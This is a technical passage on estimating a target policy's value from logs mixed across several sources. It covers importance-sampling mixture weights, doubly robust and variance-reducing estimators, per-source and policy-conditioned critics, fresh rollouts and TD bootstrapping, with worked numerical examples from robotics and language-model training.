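mixture weight = π(a|s) / μ(a|s), with μ(a|s) = Σ_j ρ_j π_j(a|s).

Here π is the target policy, i is the source that acted, and ρ_j is source j's share of the data. Weighting by the mixture is the *balance heuristic* of multiple importance sampling, which Veach and Guibas introduced in 1995 for computer graphics rendering.

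Per-source weights and mixture weights both give unbiased estimates. The mixture weight works because action a makes up a fraction μ(a|s) of the decisions recorded in state s across all sources, and multiplying by π(a|s)/μ(a|s) turns this fraction into π(a|s). For each action the target policy might take, mixture weights require only that at least one source has some chance of taking it, while per-source weights require this of every source.

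The two weights can differ greatly for the same action. Suppose the planner uses a risky grip half the time and the experts use it 1% of the time. When an expert uses it, the per-source weight for estimating the planner's value is 0.5/0.01 = 50. If the planner and the experts each supplied half the data, the mixture weight is 0.5/0.255 = 1.96.

### An example with two sources

Agarwal and colleagues' example of reducing variance by discarding data has two equally likely situations and two actions. In each situation, one action earns a reward of 10 and the other a reward of 1. The target policy picks the better action with probability 0.8, so its value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. The first source policy picks the better action with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.9. The log holds one sample from each source policy.

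With per-source weights, the first source's weighted reward is (0.8/0.2) × 10 = 40 with probability 0.2 and (0.2/0.8) × 1 = 0.25 with probability 0.8. Its mean is 8.2 and its variance is 252.81. The second source's weighted reward is 8.89 or 2, with a variance of 4.27. The average of the two weighted rewards has a variance of (252.81 + 4.27)/4 = 64.27, so using the second sample alone is far better.

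The balance heuristic uses the better action's average probability, which is 0.55. The weighted reward is (0.8/0.55) × 10 = 14.55 for the better action and (0.2/0.45) × 1 = 0.44 for the worse one, whichever source acted. The variance is 31.81 for the first sample and 17.90 for the second, and their average has a variance of 12.43. This is much lower than 64.27, but discarding the first sample gives an even lower variance.

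*Inverse-variance weighting* keeps the per-source weights but makes each source's estimate count in inverse proportion to its variance. The first source then counts for 1.7% of the result and the second for 98.3%.

| Method | Variance |
|---|---|
| Per-source weights, both samples | 64.27 |
| Per-source weights, second sample only | 4.27 |
| Balance heuristic | 12.43 |
| Inverse-variance weighting | 4.20 |
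| Doubly robust estimator with a correct reward model | 0 |

We calculated the last three figures from the paper's table of probabilities and rewards. Agarwal and colleagues report 12.43 for the balance heuristic and 4.19 for inverse-variance weighting, and do not consider a doubly robust estimator.

The balance heuristic has lower variance when the number of samples from each source is fixed. Its weighted rewards average 3.26 for the first source and 13.14 for the second, and they average 8.2 only when combined. If a coin toss picked the source of each sample, this gap would raise the variance from 12.43 to 24.61. With per-source weights, the variance would stay at 64.27 because each source's weighted rewards average 8.2.

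### Guarantees for the balance heuristic

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the balance heuristic never has a higher variance than the plain average with per-source weights. The result covers single decisions with a fixed number of independent samples from each source, and assumes that every source can take any action the target can take.

The proof compares two parts of the variance. The first, the mean squared weighted reward, is smaller with mixture weights because, for any action, the average of 1/π_i over the sources is at least 1/μ. For the better action in the example, the average of 1/0.2 and 1/0.9 is 3.06, while 1/0.55 is 1.82. The second part, the square of each source's mean, is subtracted from the first. With per-source weights, these squares are both 8.2² = 67.2. With mixture weights, the squares of 3.26 and 13.14 average 91.6, so the larger subtraction also lowers the variance.

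Veach and Guibas's bound limits how much the balance heuristic can lose to other weightings, including inverse-variance weighting and discarding a source. Suppose all rewards have the same sign, and the other method divides the credit for each outcome among the sources in non-negative shares that add up to 1. Then

Var(balance heuristic) ≤ Var(other method) + (1/n_min − 1/n) V²,

where n_min is the smallest number of samples from any source, n is the total number and V is the target's value. The balance heuristic always has the smallest mean squared part, so another method can gain only through the subtracted squares, and the last term is the most it can gain there. In the example, this allowance is (1 − 1/2) × 8.2² = 33.62, while the actual loss to inverse-variance weighting is 8.23. The allowance shrinks as every source supplies more data, but the variances shrink as well.

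Neither method is always better. Agarwal and colleagues compared them on three datasets in which a policy assigns several labels to each item. They trained the target policy on 35% of the labelled training data, one source policy on 30%, and the other on between 2% and 20%. Inverse-variance weighting had lower variance than the balance heuristic when the two source policies differed greatly, and higher variance when they were similar. Inverse-variance weighting also requires estimating the variances, but in these tests a few hundred samples were enough to come close to the ideal weights.

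### Adding a reward model

The balance heuristic's estimate still depends on which actions the sources happened to take, since a sample contributes either 14.55 or 0.44. A model that predicts the reward of each action can remove this variation. If q̂(s, a) is the prediction, a *doubly robust* estimator averages

q̂(s, π) + [π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] [r − q̂(s, a)], with q̂(s, π) = Σ_a π(a|s) q̂(s, a).

The first term is the target's expected reward according to the model, and the second corrects it with the weighted prediction error. In the two-source example, a correct model predicts 10 and 1, so the errors are zero. The first term is 8.2 in both situations, so every sample gives 8.2 and the variance is zero.

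Even an inaccurate reward model can help. If it predicted 5 for every action, the estimate would remain unbiased and its variance would be 5.12 instead of 12.43. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because, with enough data, it converges to the true value if either the reward model or the action probabilities are correct.

Kallus and colleagues prove that no better combination exists when the reward model is correct. They consider unbiased estimators with any reward function and any weights, including weights that depend on the source. The smallest possible variance is

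(1/n) {E_μ[(π(a|s)/μ(a|s))² σ²(s, a)] + Var[V(s)]},

where σ²(s, a) is the variance of the reward after action a, and V(s) is the target's value in situation s. The doubly robust estimator with mixture weights reaches this minimum. Both terms are zero in the two-source example, because the rewards are not random and both situations have the same value.

When the reward model is correct, knowing which source produced a sample cannot reduce the variance further, and the variance is the same whether the number of samples from each source is fixed or random. With an imperfect model, fixing these numbers generally lowers the variance, and the source labels help in choosing the model. Kallus and colleagues choose the model that minimises the estimate's variance within each source, rather than the one that predicts rewards most accurately.

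The developers fit the reward model on one part of the log, apply it to the rest, and then swap the parts. This procedure, called cross-fitting, prevents the model from correcting the same random errors it learned. If the sources' action probabilities are unknown, they can fit μ directly to the pooled actions, without a separate model for each source.

Kallus and colleagues tested these estimators on two datasets of handwritten digits. An action was a guess at the digit, with a reward of 1 if it was right. The target policy always followed a trained classifier. One source followed it 95% of the time and otherwise guessed at random, and the other followed it 5% of the time. They varied the ratio of the two sample sizes from 0.1 to 10 and estimated the action probabilities from the data.

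The ranking of the older methods changed with this ratio, but the new estimators were generally more accurate. Choosing the reward model by its variance within each source reduced the error by up to 45% compared with ignoring the source labels. This was also usually more accurate than using an ordinary reward model, especially when most data came from the source that guessed at random. But on one dataset, the ordinary model did better when most data came from the source close to the target.

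### Replacing the reward model with a linear system

Huh and Seo (2026), in *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation*, reduce the variance without a reward model. They use the fact that π_k(a|s)/μ(a|s) averages exactly 1 over the pooled data for every source k. The developers can therefore add any multiple of 1 − π_k(a|s)/μ(a|s) to the weighted rewards without introducing bias:

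r π(a|s)/μ(a|s) + Σ_k α_k [1 − π_k(a|s)/μ(a|s)]

The method chooses the coefficients α_k that cancel as much of the variation as possible. Huh and Seo derive them with the calculus of variations, and the answer is the solution of a system with one equation per source:

Σ_j T_ij α_j = c_i, with T_ij = E_i[π_j(a|s)/μ(a|s)] and c_i = E_i[r π(a|s)/μ(a|s)].

Both quantities are averages over source i's samples, so the log is enough to compute them if the action probabilities are known. For the two-source example, the solution is α_1 = −0.89 and α_2 = 9.09. The added term is −6.35 for the better action and +7.76 for the worse one, so 14.55 and 0.44 both become 8.2. With these ideal coefficients, the variance is zero, as it is with a correct reward model. In practice, Huh and Seo estimate the coefficients by cross-fitting.

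With known probabilities and enough data, the method is at least as precise as per-source weights, the balance heuristic or inverse-variance weighting. It matches the best doubly robust estimator if the target's probability for each action, multiplied by the action's expected reward, is a weighted sum of the sources' probabilities. Otherwise its variance is usually higher, because the added terms cannot cancel the part of that product that a weighted sum leaves out.

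Huh and Seo repeated the classification tests on four datasets. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimates for one set of handwritten digits, with known action probabilities. The columns show the number of samples from the source close to the target per sample from the distant source.

| Method | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-source weights | 0.0366 | 0.0264 | 0.0116 |
| Balance heuristic | 0.0250 | 0.0091 | 0.0053 |
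| Inverse-variance weighting | 0.0154 | 0.0075 | 0.0051 |
| Doubly robust, mixture weights | 0.0204 | 0.0058 | 0.0036 |
| Linear system | 0.0072 | 0.0047 | 0.0036 |
| Linear system with a reward model | 0.0082 | 0.0047 | 0.0036 |

Across all settings, with up to five sources, the linear system had a lower error than the three methods without a reward model in all 276 comparisons with known probabilities and in 262 of 276 with estimated ones. A version that first subtracts the reward model's predictions beat the doubly robust estimator in all 92 settings with known probabilities and in 66 of 92 with estimated ones.

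With 100 sources and 20,000 samples, the calculation took only about 20 milliseconds on a laptop. Its relative error was 0.0045, compared with 0.0075 for inverse-variance weighting and 0.0087 for the balance heuristic.

But these tests suit the method unusually well. Every source was a blend of the target policy and random guessing, so the target's probabilities were a weighted sum of the sources'. When the classifier is nearly always right, multiplying by the expected reward changes little. Human experts and a language-model planner may not be related this way. Huh and Seo also assume known probabilities and single decisions in their theory, and leave longer episodes to future work.

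### Whole episodes and a ceiling on the weights

For an episode h with many steps, the balance heuristic averages the sources' probabilities for the entire sequence of actions:

W(h) = Π_k π(A_k|S_k) / Σ_i ρ_i Π_k π_i(A_k|S_k)

The environment's probabilities appear in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so they cancel as before. Extending the balance heuristic to episodes of finite length is straightforward, but when Lai, Zou and Song wrote *Optimal Mixture Weights for Off-Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies* (2020), they knew of no earlier work that had done it.

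Now suppose the target policy itself supplied a share a of the episodes. One term of the denominator is then a Π_k π(A_k|S_k), and the other terms cannot be negative. Therefore

W(h) ≤ Π_k π(A_k|S_k) / [a Π_k π(A_k|S_k)] = 1/a.

This ceiling holds regardless of the episode's length or how much the other sources differ from the target. If the planner supplied half of the household log, no weight exceeds 2.

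The ceiling also limits how far the effective sample size can fall. Since W ≤ 1/a, W² is at most W/a. The weights average 1, so the mean squared weight is at most 1/a, and n episodes are worth at least a × n on-policy episodes. By this measure, adding episodes from other sources never makes the log worth less than the target's own episodes alone.

Per-source weights do not offer this protection. In the earlier two-action example with 20 steps, suppose 50 episodes come from the 80–20 target policy and 50 from the 50–50 policy. The mean squared per-source weight is 1 for the target's episodes and 469 for the others, or 235 overall, so a plain average of all 100 is worth less than half of one on-policy episode. With mixture weights, the mean squared weight is 1.79, and the 100 episodes are worth about 56 on-policy episodes, about six more than the target policy's 50 alone.

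The mixture also limits the damage from a poor model of the human experts. Errors in the experts' estimated action probabilities can still bias the result, but no weight can exceed 2 if the planner's probabilities are correct and the planner supplied half of the episodes.

The extra episodes may not help even when the weights have a low ceiling. If every return were −60, the planner's own average would be exactly right, while the weighted returns would range from 0 to −120. Self-normalising the weights would fix this. If the planner could not have produced any of the expert episodes, the weights would be 0 for the experts' episodes and 2 for the planner's. With 50 episodes from each, the estimate would then be the average of the planner's own returns.

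The order of averaging and multiplying matters. Suppose the planner takes the first of two actions with probability 0.1 and the experts take it with probability 0.9. Averaging their probabilities at each step gives 0.5 for either action. An episode in which the planner takes the second action ten times in a row would have a weight of (0.9/0.5)¹⁰ = 357, above the ceiling of 2. The weights would also be biased, averaging 1.41 instead of 1 after two steps. They would be correct only if a coin toss picked the source again before every step.

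### State-visit ratios

If the target supplied none of the data, the ceiling disappears and the weights can again grow exponentially with the length of the episode. In an appendix, Kallus and colleagues outline an approach that avoids the product over steps by comparing how often the policies visit each state:

w(s, a) = d_π(s) π(a|s) / Σ_i ρ_i d_i(s) π_i(a|s)

In this formula, d_i(s) is the fraction of source i's recorded steps that start in s, and ρ_i is its share of all recorded steps. The corresponding fraction for the target is d_π(s), which discounts later steps by γ.

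The gain depends on how actions affect the next state. If the actions in the two-action example had no effect on it, both policies would visit every state equally often, and the mean squared weight would be 1.36 at every step, compared with 469 for an episode of 20 steps. But when a language model writes a solution, only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. The visit ratio is therefore the product of all the earlier probability ratios, so there is no gain.

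Kallus and colleagues combine these weights with a critic q̂. Their estimate of (1 − γ) times the target's value from a starting state s_0 is

(1 − γ) q̂(s_0, π) + average of w(S, A) [R + γ q̂(S′, π) − q̂(S, A)],

where S′ is the next state. As in Retrace, the bracket is a TD error that averages zero if the critic is correct, whatever the weights are. If the weights are correct, they remove the critic's error. The estimator is therefore doubly robust, like the one for single decisions.

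The developers can estimate w without knowing how the human experts choose their actions. For any function f of state and action, the correct weights satisfy

average of w(S, A) [f(S, A) − γ f(S′, π)] = (1 − γ) f(s_0, π).

The equation requires the weighted visits to match where the target starts and where its actions lead. The only action probabilities in it are the target's. One can choose a set of functions f and adjust a model of w until the equation holds for all of them. The sources must still have visited the states and taken the actions that the target would, and a limited set of functions may not determine w accurately. Kallus and colleagues state the smallest achievable variance for this setting without a formal derivation, and their experiments cover only single decisions.

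### Different weights for each source and step

Lai and colleagues extend inverse-variance weighting to episodes with many steps. Their simplest method computes one estimate from each source and weights it by the inverse of its variance. A more flexible method estimates the expected reward at each step separately, so each source's weight can vary from step to step. The weights at each step must add up to 1, which keeps the total unbiased.

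This can help because per-decision weights usually become noisier later in the episode. Suppose half the episodes come from the 80–20 target and half from the 50–50 policy. If the variance at each step were proportional to the mean squared weight, and the steps were uncorrelated, the off-policy source would have an influence of 42% at the first step, 4% at the tenth and 0.2% at the twentieth. Rewards at different steps are usually correlated, so the actual formula uses the covariance matrix Σ_i of source i's estimates:

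α_i = Σ_i⁻¹ (Σ_j Σ_j⁻¹)⁻¹ e

Here α_i lists source i's influence at each step, the sum inside the brackets runs over the sources, and e is a vector of ones. With the true covariances, the variance is never higher than with one weight per source. A third method also sets how strongly to apply the critic's correction for each source and step.

Lai and colleagues tested the methods in a simulated recommender system, using half the data to estimate the variances and the other half to estimate the value. With only one source, this split halved the useful data and made the results worse than those of ordinary estimators. With five sources, one weight per source gave the lowest error for importance sampling, while separate weights for each step worked best for doubly robust estimators. The third method, which in theory should have had the lowest variance, did no better than the ordinary doubly robust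 estimators because inverting its estimated covariance matrices amplified the errors in them.

Like the effective sample size, these variance estimates can miss the largest weights when episodes are long, so a badly matched source can appear precise and receive too much influence. The balance heuristic avoids this problem because its weights depend only on action probabilities and the sources' shares.

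### Outside solutions from an unknown policy

In language-model training, the outside solutions often come from a model whose action probabilities are unavailable. RL-PLUS, the method of Dong and colleagues, adds such solutions to the model's own attempts, as LUFFY does, but gives each outside token a mixture ratio:

2π(a|s) / [π_out(a|s) + π_old(a|s)]

π is the model being updated, π_old is the version before the update, and π_out is the unknown outside policy. Dividing by π_out alone could produce extreme ratios, and dividing by π_old alone would treat the outside solution as the model's own. With both in the denominator, the ratio cannot exceed 2π/π_old, which stays near or below 2 while updates are small.

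Since π_out is unknown, Dong and colleagues replace it with an even blend of π_old and a uniform policy, which gives every token the same probability u. They justify this by supposing that the outside policy is equally likely to be either of the two, and choosing the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. If the substitution is made token by token, the ratio becomes

2π(a|s) / [1.5 π_old(a|s) + 0.5u].

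This formula no longer includes the outside model. At the start of an update, when π equals π_old, the ratio is about 1.33 for every token whose probability is well above u. If the outside model gave a token a probability of 0.9 and the model in training gives it 0.01, the mixture ratio with the true probabilities would be 0.022, so the proxy makes it about 60 times larger. This may help the model learn unfamiliar steps, but it does not correct for the difference between the two policies.

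The balance heuristic applies the mixture denominator to samples from both policies, and only the combined estimate is unbiased. RL-PLUS applies that denominator only to the outside solutions and uses the ordinary ratio π/π_old for the model's own attempts, so it would differ from the balance heuristic even with the true probabilities. Dong and colleagues accept what they call a "controlled, bounded distortion error" in exchange for more stable training.

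The RL-PLUS paper reports that its method scored 5.2 points higher on average over six mathematics benchmarks than fine-tuning followed by GRPO. It also reports average relative improvements over GRPO as high as 69.2% across several model families. These gains also reflect two other changes. RL-PLUS multiplies a token's advantage by a chosen power of (1 − π(a|s)), which emphasises correct steps to which the model assigns low probability, and it removes the usual clipping of the ratios. The comparison with fine-tuning also calls for caution because Limozin and colleagues found software bugs in similar comparisons.

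## Separating the sources

The developers don't need action probabilities if they keep the experts' returns separate from the planner's or run the planner again to collect new returns.

### One value function per source

If the log records who was in control, the developers can fit one value function to the expert episodes and another to the planner episodes. Differences between the sources then no longer add to the variance of the returns that train each function. At the starting state of the evenly divided household log, the variance within each source averages 125, compared with 525 for the pooled returns. The source offset also disappears, because each advantage compares a return with the value of the source that produced it. The expert's needless detour therefore gets a negative advantage, and the planner's better grasp gets a positive one.

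The drawback is that each function learns from less data, which is why Peng and colleagues fitted a single value function to their whole replay buffer. If source i has n_i returns from a state, their average has an expected squared error of σ_i²/n_i. As an estimate of the same source's value, the pooled average has a squared error of at least the squared source offset. A separate fit is therefore more accurate, roughly, when

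σ_i²/n_i < [V_i(s) − Vbar(s)]².

For the planner, the offset is 20 steps and the variance is 225, so a single return is a better estimate than the pooled value. If the offset were 5 steps, it would take about 9 returns from the state to do better than the pooled value, and if it were 1 step, about 225.

The number of sources matters too. Suppose M sources have the same variance σ² and supply fixed numbers of returns from a state, n in total. Averaged over the log, the squared error is Mσ²/n with separate fits. With a pooled fit it is σ²/n + B, where B is the between-policy variance. Separate fits are better when

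B > (M − 1)σ²/n.

With 200 returns, a standard deviation of 15 and two equally represented sources, separate fits are more accurate than a pooled fit if the sources' values are more than about 2 steps apart. With 50 sources, the standard deviation of their values would have to exceed 7.4 steps. Peng and colleagues' choice of a pooled fit was therefore reasonable for a replay buffer, which holds many similar versions of one policy. A log of experts and a planner has only a few sources, and they differ greatly, which favours separate fits.

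A compromise is to average the planner's own mean, with weight w, and an estimate V from elsewhere, with weight 1 − w. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, work out the best weight when V is fixed before the new returns arrive. If V is wrong by Δ, then

expected squared error = w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²Δ²,

which is smallest at w = Δ²/(Δ² + σ²/n). Nine planner returns give a mean with a variance of 25. If V is 5 steps off, the best weight is one half and the expected squared error is 12.5, half that of either estimate alone. For the household log, V should come from the experts' data only, because the formula assumes that its error is unrelated to the planner's returns.

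Δ is unknown, so *V0.5* estimates Δ² as the squared gap between V and the new mean, minus the largest variance the new mean could have, or as zero if the result is negative. Rewards are 1 for success and −1 for failure. With four attempts, the method uses V alone unless the observed success rate differs from the predicted one by more than 25 percentage points. If V predicts a 60% success rate and all four attempts fail, the weight on the new mean is 0.83.

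### Telling one network which policy is acting

A single network can also separate the sources if it receives the source's label along with the state. The prediction that minimizes squared error is then V_i(s), as with separate fits. But because the sources share most of the network's parameters, the network can still learn from expert episodes that more dishes take more time, which also improves its predictions for the planner.

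For a replay buffer, the label can be the training iteration. *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a 2017 finding that this label alone was enough to stabilise Q-learning, a form of TD learning, when several agents learned at once and kept changing their behaviour.

A label gives the network no information about a policy that is missing from the data, such as next month's version of the planner. *Policy-conditioned value functions* replace the label with a description of the policy. *What About Inputing Policy in Value Function* (2020) writes such a function as V(s, π), which should equal V_π(s) for every state and policy. A network trained on some policies is meant to predict the values of others.

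Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Evaluation Networks*, point out that value functions are usually trained on data from many past policies without any indication of which policy produced which data. Their network takes only a policy as input and predicts its average return over whole episodes. They describe the policy by recording the actions it would take in a set of *probing states*, and call the result a fingerprint. The probing states start as random noise, and training adjusts them together with the network.

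Harb and colleagues tested the method on Cart Pole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. The training data came from random policies with average returns of at most 30 out of a possible 100. They then adjusted new policies to increase the network's predictions, without using new episodes to guide the changes. With fingerprints from 20 probing states, policies with several layers reached nearly the maximum return. The method failed when the network received the policies' raw parameters.

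*Parameter-Based Value Functions* (Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) did use raw parameters, and extended the idea to functions that also take the state as input. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, a network trained on Monte-Carlo returns was used to improve five new policies. These averaged 297, while the best policy in the training data had scored 225. The policies were small, however, and deeper ones gave similar results only in the simplest environments. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022) later combined this approach with fingerprints, so the policies no longer had to share an architecture. Three probing states were enough to guide a random policy to optimal behaviour on Swimmer.

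These experiments show that the predictions can help find better policies, which is a weaker result than accurately predicting a new policy's value. In another test, Faccio and colleagues used a fixed dataset in which the policy changed every 200 steps. No policy had a complete return, so they trained the value function with TD learning. New policies built from its predictions scored 237, compared with a best score of 58 in the data, but further training reduced this to 167, and they would not have known when to stop without test runs.

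The household log has a more basic limitation, because it contains data from only two policies. Harb and colleagues used 2,000 policies for Swimmer, with 500 episodes from each. A network trained on two policy descriptions could match both values and still predict almost anything for a third policy.

*Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which value predictions for a changing policy remain reliable. The theory assumes that action values are a linear function of known features of the policy, state and action. The data must cover the combinations of features that matter for the new policy, but don't have to include every action in every state. The algorithm collects new data when this coverage becomes too poor, and evaluates the policy again when it differs too much from the last one evaluated. The guarantee therefore applies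 to gradual changes, and would not justify predicting the planner's value from the experts' episodes alone.

### Describing a policy by its record

A fingerprint is impractical for human experts, who have no parameters to read and could not respond sensibly to probing states made from noise. But the developers can describe any policy by its past results. In *V0*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a value model that takes 256 problems a language model has attempted, with the outcome of each, and predicts the language model's chance of solving a new problem. They trained it on the records of many successive versions of three language models.

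Given one problem the policy usually solved and one it usually failed, neither of which appeared in training, V0 ranked them correctly about 70% of the time. An ordinary value model, updated continually alongside the policy, did so 51% to 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. V0's rankings also remained accurate for model architectures absent from its training data. Its predicted success rates were less precise, with a typical error of about 0.4, although part of this is noise in the measured rates, each averaged over only ten attempts.

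V0 could also reduce its training error by predicting from the policy's overall strength alone and ignoring the new problem, since a policy with a good record is more likely to succeed on any problem. To discourage this, the training compares pairs of problems under the same record, so overall strength can't distinguish them.

*V0.5* uses V0's prediction as V in the weighted average above, and samples more attempts when the two values being averaged disagree. It reports improvements of around 10% over GRPO across six mathematics benchmarks, even with groups of only four attempts. Neither method evaluates partial solutions, because V0 predicts success only from the initial problem.

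*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) evaluates partial solutions with a critic that is a language model. The critic writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its instructions include the size of the model in training and that model's recent average reward, for example 8 billion parameters and 0.29. Including this information improved results at every stage of training. Even a strong model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 was a poor judge of a partial solution's value without enough knowledge of the model that would finish it.

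The critic is also instructed to infer the model's ability from the partial solution. This makes sense when one model writes the whole solution, as in these experiments. If an expert had written the opening and a weaker model had to finish it, the critic would probably overestimate the chance of success.

### Fresh returns from recorded states

The developers can also keep the recorded states and discard the outcomes. They start the planner from a state in the log, let it finish, and average the returns over several runs. This gives an unbiased estimate of the planner's value from that state, whichever policy reached it in the log. Unlike importance weighting, this method does not require the experts to have tried every action the planner might take. If the planner sometimes gets stuck with a grip that no expert uses, the new runs will include those failures.

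*Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the two roles the *generator* and the *completer*. The generator writes solutions, which supply the states. The completer continues each partial solution several times, and the share of continuations that reach the correct answer estimates the completer's value from that state. The generator affects only which states receive an estimate.

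This separation lets developers choose solutions by their outcome without biasing the values. Liu and colleagues generated 128 solutions to each problem and kept six, balancing correct and incorrect ones as evenly as possible. For a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, averaging the original outcomes of those six could give a success rate of 50%, while new completions from the start of the problem would still average 10%. Liu and colleagues used the same model to generate solutions and to complete them, so they did not test states from a different policy, but the calculation would be the same.

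A language model can restart from any partial solution because the state is simply the text so far. If the true success probability is p, the average of K continuations has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/K).

At p = 0.5, the standard error of the plain average is 0.18 for K = 8, 0.125 for K = 16 and 0.04 for K = 128. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* that no unbiased estimate based only on the same K outcomes has lower variance than this average.

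Greater precision therefore requires more continuations or other information. Sun and colleagues add the estimate from the next reasoning step, because a state's value equals the average value of the states the policy might reach next. In a simulation, this made 8 continuations about as precise as 10. With a mixed log, the combined estimate would be too high if an expert wrote the next step, because that step would often be better than the completer's own.

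The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Liu and colleagues ran 16 completions from every step of the six chosen solutions. If each solution had 10 steps, this would mean 960 completions per problem, or 7.2 million for their 7,500 training problems. The method improved accuracy on the MATH benchmark by 1 to 7.6 percentage points for all seven models they tested, but they say it still requires a lot of computation.

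Precise reference values take even more computation. Li and colleagues checked their critics against reference values at 19 positions in each of 64 responses, using at least 128 continuations per position, for a total of more than 155,000. Training a critic doesn't require such precision at each state, because independent errors partly cancel when the network learns from many similar states.

Most physical tasks are harder to restart. Someone could rearrange the dishes to match a photograph, but the robot's grip and the position of a slipping plate would be hard to reproduce. To estimate the planner's value from one state to within about 3 steps, they would have to do this 25 times. A simulator can restore a state exactly, but the average would then estimate the planner's value in the simulator.

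### Leaving out or down-weighting data

The simplest correction is to drop the expert episodes. At the starting state, this gives the same estimate as a separate fit for the planner. But a critic trained only on the planner's episodes would have no data from states that only the experts reach, such as a half-cleared table after 10 steps.

Reducing the experts' weight by hand still produces a pooled value. If each expert return counts one tenth as much as a planner return, the average converges to −56.4 instead of −60. Its mean squared error is about 17, almost four times that of the planner's returns alone. The best combined weight for all the expert returns would be only 0.3%, which would reduce the error from 4.50 to 4.49.

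When the data comes from successive versions of one policy, the developers can filter the data by age. On-policy training filters most strictly, discarding each batch after one update, while a replay buffer like Peng and colleagues' drops only the oldest episodes. Suppose the planner becomes one step faster with each version, and each version supplies 10 returns with a standard deviation of 15. The table shows the error in estimating the newest version's value from the average return of the most recent versions.

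| Versions kept | Bias (steps) | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 11.25 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 22.5 |

Keeping four versions works best here, and keeping ten is no better than keeping one. If the planner improved by two steps per version, keeping three would work best. A fixed buffer size can therefore be too small when learning is slow and too large when it is fast.

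Bai and colleagues study how often to sample old and new data for a critic that takes the policy as an input and learns by TD. Old returns don't bias this critic in the same way, but there is a different trade-off between sampling widely from the buffer, which reduces random error, and sampling recent data, which better match the situations the current policy encounters. Assuming independent samples, they derive how to sample from the buffer so that the critic reaches a chosen accuracy with as few samples as possible.

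Filtering by outcome is riskier than filtering by source or age, because it biases the average even when all the data come from one policy. If the developers treat the one planner run in ten that gets stuck as a malfunction and discard it, they will estimate the planner's value as −55 instead of −60. If the return records only success or failure and they keep only the successes, every state will appear to have a value of 1. Removing incorrect expert solutions, as Yan and colleagues did, is sensible when the aim is to give a model good examples to imitate, but the remaining rewards no longer measure how often the expert succeeds.

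## Bootstrapping from the current policy, and what experiments show

The developers can also use TD learning to estimate the planner's value from the whole log. At each recorded next state, they compute the action the current planner would take and use the critic's value for that action in the target. This requires no importance weights, no record of who was in control and no new runs.

### Choosing the next action

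Suppose action a in state s earned reward r and led to state s′. The target for Q(s, a) is

r + γ Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from π(·|s′),

where π is the current policy. The log supplies everything except a′. Once the robot has started a particular grasp, the outcome depends on the plate and the gripper, not on who chose the grasp, so an expert's step is as informative as the planner's. The only later choice in the target is a′, and π makes that choice itself, so there is nothing to reweight. With a table of values and enough visits to every state and action that matters, repeated updates converge to the action values of π, whatever each source's share of the log. Averaging Q(s, a) over actions drawn from π then gives V_π(s).

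The method needs samples of the planner's choices but not their probabilities, so it also works with a planner that returns only its chosen action. The formula does not use the experts' probabilities either.

A critic can also take a′ from the log, a method called SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action). Its target depends on whoever was in control at s′. In the earlier log of stacked plates, every episode that came through state u failed, because the planner always lifted the stack from the top. Suppose the developers retrain the planner and it now lifts from the bottom 70% of the time. SARSA and complete returns would both still value u at 0. A critic that samples a′ from the new planner gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which is correct, even though no recorded episode went from u to a success. The critic learned from the experts' episodes that lifting from the bottom works, and from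 the planner's episodes that u leads to the same stack.

### Errors that feed back

Suppose the retrained planner tends to grasp plates by the rim, which neither source ever did. The critic has to extrapolate a value for that grasp. If it predicts −30 when the true value is −70, the target for the previous step is 40 steps too high, and later updates pass the error further back. A complete return contains no predictions, so it can't contain this error. If the planner trains on the critic's values, it will choose the rim more often, and the inflated value will enter more targets. New episodes would eventually correct the mistake, but a fixed log has no rim grasps to correct it with.

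Small errors matter too. If every target is half a step too high, the error accumulates to 30 steps over a 60-step planner episode.

The estimates can even grow without limit. Take a critic with a single parameter w that gives state A the value w and state B the value 2w. A leads to B and B leads to the end of the episode, both without reward, so the true values are zero. With γ = 0.99, the TD update for the step from A to B is

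w ← w + η [0.99 × 2w − w] = (1 + 0.98η) w.

With η = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, so 50 updates multiply it by about 107. An update for the step from B to the end would multiply w by 0.6, which more than reverses the growth from one update. On-policy data contain this second step as often as the first, because every episode that reaches B continues from there. An off-policy log may lack it, for instance if a safety stop ended the recording at B.

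The divergence requires bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data together, a combination researchers call the *deadly triad*. Complete returns would give A a fixed target of zero, a table would store the values of A and B separately, and on-policy data would include the missing step. Yang and colleagues, whose method ALOE samples its next actions from the current policy, consider the triad especially serious for robots, because rewards are rare and the log covers many of the current policy's actions poorly.

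One common precaution is a *target network*, a slowly changing copy of the critic that supplies the predictions in the targets. In ALOE, the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic after each update. A target network slows the feedback but does not correct a wrong prediction.

### Action chunks

Many robot policies generate a short sequence of actions, called a *chunk*, from each observation. ALOE's critic scores chunks of 50 actions, or about 1.7 seconds of movement. Its target adds up the rewards during the recorded chunk and then bootstraps from a new chunk generated by the current policy. A success at the end of a 2,000-step episode can then affect the value estimate at the start after 40 backups instead of 2,000.

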